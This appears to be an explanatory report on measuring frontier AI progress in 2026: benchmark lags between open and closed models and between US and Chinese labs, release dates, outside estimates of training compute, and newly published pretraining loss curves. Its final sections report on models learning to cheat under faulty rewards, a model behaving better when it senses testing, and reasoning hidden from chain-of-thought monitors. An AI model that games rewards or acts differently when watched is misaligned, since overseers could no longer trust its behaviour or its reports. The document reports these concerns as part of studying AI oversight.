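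### Public tests and private ones

The longest estimates come from tests whose questions are not public. In 2026, outside researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed 4.3 months later. By the time of the study, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

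This suggests that public tests make followers' models look better than they are, because their developers may train on leaked questions or tune their models to well-known tests. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found the same pattern when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. The two private benchmarks showed the largest gaps. *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian-language article from takoekino.pro, gives some of the scores. On the public GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private cybersecurity test, DeepSeek's model scored about 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

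Private tests differ from public ones in subject as well as secrecy, though, and lean towards areas such as abstract reasoning. The lag on private tests may also look too long because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, and because OpenAI can see most of the FrontierMath answers. Public tests probably do understate how far followers lag, but not necessarily by a factor of two.

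### The gap between the US and China

The gap between the US and China resembles the gap between closed and open models, because the best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese. The two comparisons still differ, since Ergo is American and open, and Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier after testing it in April 2026. In its own technical report, DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were less than three months old. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI also found that the gap was widening, while Artificial Analysis' index showed it as fairly steady. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which is a lag of six months.

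Estimates of the gap between Chinese and U.S. models varied most for Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months. The headline of *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, on flanders-china.be, put the new gap at a couple of weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six. He expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, and noted that its preliminary ECI was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

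The choice of index can account for much of the difference between lag estimates. When Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above it on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Fable 5, the older of the two, had been out for 37 days, so Raschka's rule would give a lag of about five weeks. On the same company's Progress Index, Raschka found a lag of 95 days. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on July 27, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which is 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. The two lags differ by 58 days, of which 11 come from waiting for the weights and 47 from the choice of index.

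Rankings change even faster. By mid-September K3 had fallen from third place to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by December K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, was three months behind on the Progress Index and 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on the Intelligence Index. Three months is the best current estimate of the lag on public tests. If the lag is still twice as long on private tests, it would be about six months there.

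A shorter lag can also mean a larger difference in ability. Mowshowitz wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now". In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's article *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the slower rate, a follower six months behind would have a horizon 59% as long as the leader's, compared with 55% for a follower only four months behind at the faster rate.

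Extrapolating a shrinking lag between open and closed models is risky. Mozilla calculated that the time horizon of open models was doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months, which would close a 4.4-month lag in about 11 months. Jamie Dborin, co-founder of the AI company Doubleword, had made a bolder forecast in *Prediction* that a frontier open model would come out on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured the lag at 93 days.

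### What counts as the release date

Labs often announce a model, give it to selected users and release it to the public on different days. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025. That 117-day gap is nearly as long as the lag Epoch AI found between open and closed models. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public on October 13. An open-weight model's weights may come out after the paid service, as Kimi K3's did.

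A lab may also update a model without changing its name. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, but the version that scores 129.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) dates from that November. Assigning its score to May would date the capability six months too early. Newer versions can also score lower. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.0 and the June version 121.8, though their uncertainty intervals overlap.

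Claude Mythos Preview had two versions that outsiders could easily have taken for one model. AISI tested both on a simulated attack on a company network. The earlier version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The later version, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, completed it in 6 of 10.

### Delays for safety and policy

For most of the period these charts cover, labs delayed launches mainly for commercial or technical reasons. In 2026, safety decisions and government orders began to change the release dates of the most capable models, which are the dates used to calculate how far one lab is behind another.

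In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could fix the software flaws it could find. Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber in a similar way. Trackers differ on whether to count such models. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index includes Mythos Preview, while Raschka counts only models the public can use. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic reached that level about two months earlier than Raschka's chart shows.

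On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, and Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Raschka still dates Fable 5's score to June 9. Counting from its return would cut Ergo's lag from 177 days to 155. During the withdrawal, a comparison of only the models on sale would have shown China closer to the US, although American labs had lost none of their technical lead.

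Lawfare adds that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so that model also has two possible dates. GPT-6.1 Astra has no release date. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it because it fell short of the company's alignment standards. In late October, OpenAI's highest public ECI was still GPT-6 Astra's 169, so a chart of releases would show a pause even though OpenAI had kept training new models.

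These delays differ between labs. American labs may also wait while the government examines a model before launch. A lab that does less work on safeguards can launch sooner after training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cybersecurity and biology tasks that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it. If the leaders hold models back for longer than the followers do, the lag between releases will be shorter than the lag in their technology. A shrinking release lag in 2026 could then partly reflect more caution in the US.

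### More releases or faster progress

OpenAI released six main versions of GPT-5 in eight and a half months. Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 show how much each one added.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous one | ECI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | 98 | 149.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 28 | 153.7 | +4.0 |
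| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 56 | 155.9 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 28 | 156.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 | 158.2 | +2.1 |

The five updates added 8.2 points, a rate of 11.6 points a year. That is slightly below the 14 a year that Epoch AI estimates across reasoning models, so OpenAI was releasing small improvements often and not progressing unusually fast. Most of these improvements are too small to measure with confidence. The 90% interval for GPT-5.4 alone runs from 153.4 to 164.0.

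Google DeepMind shows the opposite pattern. Its best score barely moved from February, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, to early September, when Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157. Gemini 4 Argon then scored 166 in October. The scores come from different editions of the index, but they imply a gain of roughly 9 points in eight months, similar to OpenAI's pace. Google's progress would have looked like a stall over the summer alone and a sudden acceleration over the autumn alone.

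A change in how often a lab releases models can look like a change in how fast it improves them. Suppose a lab improves its models steadily by 14 ECI points a year and releases one every six months. On average, its public model is three months behind its internal work. If the lab switches to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a month, and its public scores gain about three extra points during the switch. Someone tracking the scores would see a burst of progress and then a return to the old rate. More frequent releases also give a lab more chances to set a record by luck.

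## Estimating training compute from outside

Trackers also estimate a model's training compute, because release dates don't measure how much work went into it. They count compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the largest models need more than 10²⁵. If a lab doesn't publish the number, outsiders can estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips and how long they ran. Epoch AI prefers the first method in its *Estimation* guide, because the second usually requires guessing how efficiently the chips worked.

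### Two formulas

The first formula is

C = 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, with each token counted every time it is used in training. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. For those models, N counts only the active parameters.

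The second formula is

C = G × t × P × U

G is the number of chips, t is the training time in seconds, P is a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical utilisation for large runs. Peak speed depends on the number format, since chips calculate faster with less precise numbers.

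OpenAI never published these figures for GPT-4. In July 2023 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis released what it had gathered about the model, in Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023). The leaked data put the run at around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and the leaked utilisation was about a third. With 95 days as the midpoint:

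25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Using 90 or 100 days changes the estimate by only about 5%. The accuracy of the leak matters far more, so Epoch AI rates its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative", its lowest confidence level.

### Checking DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to use both formulas and compare the results. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, out of 671 billion in total, and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

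6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reported using Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so they must have run at about 33% of their peak. That is plausible, because *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining on H800s, which have slower memory and connections than H100s. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million hours from its own formulas, which is close to DeepSeek's figure.

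The check is loose enough that it rules out a fivefold understatement of training hours but not a twofold one. If DeepSeek had used twice as many hours as it reported, utilisation at the ordinary peak would have been 17%, which is still believable. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in a low-precision format called FP8, and measured against the H800's higher FP8 peak, utilisation was only about 22%. Anyone can count V3's parameters because it is an open-weight model, but they have to trust DeepSeek about the number of training tokens.

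DeepSeek calculated its widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek states in its technical report that this excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, and the price of the chips if DeepSeek bought them. It covers one training run, so it isn't comparable with an American lab's annual budget, which funds a whole research programme.

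Denain and Wu estimated how much of a lab's spending on research and development (R&D) compute goes to final training runs. Two of the three companies they studied, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
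| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, a $5.6 million run would imply total R&D compute spending of $25 million to $58 million. The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been from $5 million to $51 million.

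### When a lab discloses almost nothing

Such disclosure has become rarer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers annually, found that their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the subjects they were most secretive about. Some labs offer hints. According to a note Willison (2025) published, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, a training compute threshold used in some AI rules. This gives a rough cost and an upper limit on compute, but no estimate of the actual amount.

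For a closed model, Epoch AI starts with whatever hardware evidence it can find. For GPT-4.5, it used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and a third party's estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and cost $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives a total cost of $130 million and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion, though all three are unlikely to be low or high at once. The geometric means of the three ranges (about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12) give about $390 million. With that many chips and days and typical utilisation, the run would have used 2 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly ten times GPT-4's compute.

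Spending reports help limit estimates of training compute, because a lab can't spend more on one run than its total compute spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which takes that to include experiments. But such reports can be unreliable too. OpenAI's 2024 figures came from documents it had shown to investors that September, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

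Electricity use gives another estimate of how many chips a lab has. Epoch AI calculates the power a training run draws by multiplying the chips' power by 1.82 for the surrounding servers and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. An H100 uses 700 watts, or nearly 1.4 kilowatts with these additions, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 73,000 of them.

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its computing capacity as a series of year-end figures: about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines such disclosures with financial filings and analysts' estimates to compare five labs' capacity in units of one H100's computing power.

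| Lab | Compute in December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals for Google's and Meta's compute are wide because outsiders don't know how much of each parent company's hardware goes to its AI lab. The totals also include compute used to serve customers, so they can't be used to work out how much went into any one model.

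When there is little evidence about hardware or spending, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Using models whose compute is known, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. A lab with unusually efficient methods will appear to have used more compute than it did. Because the estimates assume that compute improves scores, they can't be used to test whether it does, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such studies.

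Epoch AI labels every record with one of three confidence levels, each corresponding to a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" a factor of 10 and "Speculative" a factor of 31. These errors are large even for a quantity that grows as quickly as training compute, which Epoch AI says has risen 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a factor of 3 equals about nine months of growth and a factor of 31 more than two years. For GPT-4, the speculative interval runs from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.5.

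### Estimates for 2026

OpenAI disclosed more than usual about GPT-6 Astra. It said the training run was its largest and used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell. One sentence in that article refers to 100,000 server racks instead of chips. Each rack holds 72 chips, so relying on that sentence would inflate a compute estimate 72-fold.

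The length of the run is less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days without naming a source, and puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the format usually assumed for such estimates. At 30% to 50% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP over that period, about 30 to 60 times the estimate for GPT-4. The total could be higher if OpenAI used FP8 or many more than 100,000 chips, and lower if much of the run was reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently.

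Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4. At the long-term trend of 4.4-fold a year, compute would have grown about 170-fold in that time, so OpenAI's largest runs appear to have grown more slowly. Huang expects the next run to use 400,000 chips.

Evidence about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is weaker. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that its training took around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes him and notes that this roughly matches Epoch AI's trend, but its author found no reliable estimates for recent models. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* uses power and chips to estimate about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for both Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The two estimates for Mythos are close, but both are inferred from the hardware Anthropic could have used.

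In 2025, Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that he did not expect a 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run until 2027. These estimates are near that level, but they are too uncertain, and too vague about which stages of training they cover, to show whether he was wrong.

### Why compute says less about capability

For years OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each new whole-number generation of GPT as for the previous one. GPT-5 broke this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released about five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores roughly 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI.

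The explanation is post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. Until late 2024, most labs used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then new methods for training reasoning models let labs get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more data, and it was under competitive pressure to release something soon.

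GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute also rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Tracking only the final runs would miss this growth and show a decline.

However, one estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Post-training compute is also harder to estimate than pretraining compute. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at each task, and the formula based on training tokens doesn't count the compute used to generate them. Estimates based on chip time depend on a utilisation rate that few outsiders know. Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and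 1% to 10% in their appendix.

Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to reason when it answers. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness varied widely with reasoning effort, although every result came from the same training run. Labs are devoting more of their hardware to running models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference (running finished models) in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. But much of the inference total reflects a growing number of customers, and the split doesn't show how much compute goes to longer reasoning.

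Some of the compute behind a model may have been used for a different model. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of one of its R1 reasoning models, and Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. When a large model generates training data for a small one, it is unclear how much of the large model's compute should count towards the small one. Leaving it out makes the small model's developer look more efficient than it is.

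Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the requirement falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but cautions that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. A lab could match a two-year-old model with a ninth of its compute if the requirement falls threefold a year, or a hundredth if it falls tenfold. Even an exact FLOP count would therefore leave much uncertainty about how capable the resulting model was.

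Labs also differ in how well they use their compute. According to Transformer, Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Anthropic probably had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet it led Arena three months later. METR later found that growth in compute did not cause the 2026 speed-up in Anthropic's research. Compute still limits which training runs a lab can attempt, so large new data centres are a reason to expect larger models. How much better those models will be depends on efficiency, which outsiders can't infer from a data centre's size.

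## Pretraining loss as a measure shared between labs

Pretraining loss measures one result of training, how well the base model predicts text it hasn't trained on, whereas training compute measures an input. Labs track their loss closely but almost never publish it. On November 22, 2026, however, OpenAI released its figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic released its own on December 4.

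### From probabilities to a score

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To score a base model, testers run it on text that the lab kept out of training and record the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. The score is

log-perplexity = average of −ln p(next token)

A token that the model gave a 90% probability adds 0.11 to the total before averaging, one at 50% adds 0.69, and one at 1% adds 4.6. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss.

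Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5's log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7.

Both numbers depend on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one lab's tokens hold four bytes of text on average and another's hold three. If the first lab's model scores 0.90 per token, an equally good predictor at the second lab would score 0.675, because each of its tokens contains less to predict. Bits per byte removes this difference:

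bits per byte = (log-perplexity / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

Both models get 0.325.

### What OpenAI published

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured its base models on a fixed, held-out snapshot of its own code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company relies on this test more than any other to judge its pretraining. He matched levels of loss with the abilities that appeared at each.

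| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A 2026 model | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | None yet | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the last row but doesn't know what they will be. He also says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss values. The table therefore offers little help in predicting what a model at 0.70 could do. Mowshowitz adds that almost everything about the models was improving over the same years, so the link between a particular loss and the breakthroughs in mathematics may be partly coincidence.

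Pachocki nevertheless wants labs to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. A lab would promise not to go below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour.

Loss has an advantage over training compute as the basis for such a limit because it reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. This advantage matters more than outsiders had realised. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's disclosures, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Unless Claude Mythos Preview was an exception, the outside estimates of around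 10²⁷ FLOP for it were at least ten times too high.

### A sevenfold acceleration

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The lines meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's figure of 0.732 for an unreleased model.

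If the loss kept falling at the new rate from 0.732 in November, it would reach Pachocki's 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and about two years and four months to reach 0.68.

An acceleration is surprising because loss normally shows diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss falls as a power law as model size, data and compute grow. Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so if a lab multiplied its compute by the same amount every year, its loss would fall by less each year. For the fall to speed up, OpenAI must have increased its compute much faster than before, found better methods or data, or both.

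The size of the acceleration is uncertain because OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, few of which came out after it began. 机器之心 reports that METR puts it at roughly 4 to 10 times. METR also found no comparable acceleration in the ECI, so a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in measured capability.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) makes a similar case in more detail in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the Spud model, from around March 2026, in much the same terms. On this account, the steep fall comes from a backlog of research and should slow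 once OpenAI has applied it.

The figures partly support gw. GPT-4.5 had already reached 0.876 in February 2025, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same in April 2026. OpenAI therefore spent the first part of its apparent surge returning to its earlier level, probably with a cheaper model. But GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, seven months after GPT-5.5, was far below the score of any model OpenAI had released before. A return to an earlier level doesn't explain that fall, although a delayed increase in scale might.

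Anthropic's curve offers another check. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published it on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Mowshowitz had thought that securities law might keep the newly listed company from publishing it before mid-December. 机器之心 gives the curve's values, which include these.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
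| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and about twice as fast, by 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the internal model. These rates are calculated between endpoints, not fitted like METR's, so the three-year average could hide a steep drop shortly before Mythos Preview. Even so, a doubling is much less than a sevenfold increase, which suggests that OpenAI's sharp bend is due in good part to its own slow years.

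### Why most labs' figures can't be compared

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's losses are around a third of OpenAI's, for example, but its models are not three times as good at prediction.

Microsoft's figure is an exception. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores measure the same thing in the same units because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman said other labs would need different test data, since Microsoft's access to OpenAI's was a special case, and might have to report bits per byte.

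Bits per byte corrects for differences in tokenizers but not in training data. Models are best at predicting the kind of text they trained on, so a lab that trained on more code would do better on OpenAI's test even if its model was no more capable in general. OpenAI gives the example of its own GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training data makes their loss on code a poor guide to their general ability.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran into this problem when they trained small models on public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they could not compare the models by their loss on one fixed dataset, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. They estimated that better data had cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods 3.7-fold. If the same is roughly true of frontier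 models, much of the labs' progress comes from better data, which is also what makes their losses hardest to compare.

Even the Microsoft comparison has this problem, because OpenAI's models may have trained on other parts of the same codebase or on code written in the same style. That would give them an advantage over MAI-2 Base unrelated to general ability. Microsoft's result also describes only a base model, and MAI-2 could end up ahead of or behind GPT-5.6 Sol after further training.

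### Could the curve be wrong?

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. The dataset is also private, so outsiders can't inspect it or rerun the test. The small size probably matters less for the trend than for a single score, because every model is tested on the same text. An unusually easy or difficult sample shifts all the scores in the same direction, so most of that error cancels when comparing models. Differences in the third decimal place, such as o3's 0.902 against GPT-4o's 0.904, still mean very little.

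A change of tokenizer could distort the curve more. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary when it introduced GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the published figures may not allow for this. If the new tokens held 5% more text on average, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to about 0.96 in the new units. The chart would then understate progress before GPT-4o and exaggerate the later acceleration. A tokenizer change alone could explain the 2026 fall from 0.904 to 0.761 only if each new token held about 16% less text, which would also make the models more expensive to run.

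The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but doesn't rule it out. One possible cause is that the snapshot used as test data is recent and partly AI-written, so newer models predict it unusually well because they trained on similar code. OpenAI could test for this by publishing the same curve for older code and for ordinary prose. Anthropic's curve is some evidence against a pure artefact, since it also reached new lows in 2026 on different data, but it can't confirm how steep OpenAI's fall was.

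Loss also has a floor that no model can go below, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. Nobody knows where that floor is. If it were 0.60 for OpenAI's data, GPT-6.2 Astra would have eliminated about half of the avoidable loss that remained after GPT-4; if it were 0.30, about a quarter. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, with smaller reductions in loss corresponding to larger gains in ability. If loss falls more slowly in the future, it could therefore mean either that pretraining has stalled or that it is nearly perfect.

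For now, the figures are evidence against the view that pretraining has stopped producing better models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed them as rare confirmation from a closed lab. At the end of 2025, someone looking at the same chart could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had stopped producing better models.

### Progress that loss misses

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same pretraining loss, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart and they differ by about 28 points on the ECI. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reinforcement learning and other post-training, which pretraining loss does not measure. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's comparison uses Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

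| Model | Log-perplexity of base model | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.5.

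Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses, and his proposal allows for other measurements alongside it. Kaplan's second objection would apply even to a limit that combined loss with other measurements. Labs normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want theirs to look high. They would give up almost nothing by raising it, because customers don't pay for low loss. A lab could, for example, alter the last stage of pretraining to worsen the measured loss without harming the finished model. To get a lower score on a capability index, by contrast, the lab would have to weaken its product or misreport the results.

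Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push labs to use more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He cites automated audits of four recent Claude models, which measured a rate of misaligned behaviour of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan recognises that this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

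OpenAI has the opposite concern. As loss falls, models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so chain-of-thought monitors have less of it to check. Kaplan accepts this but expects stronger pretraining to produce better monitoring models too. Where to set a limit therefore depends on whether hidden reasoning or faulty rewards is the greater danger, which can't be determined from loss figures.

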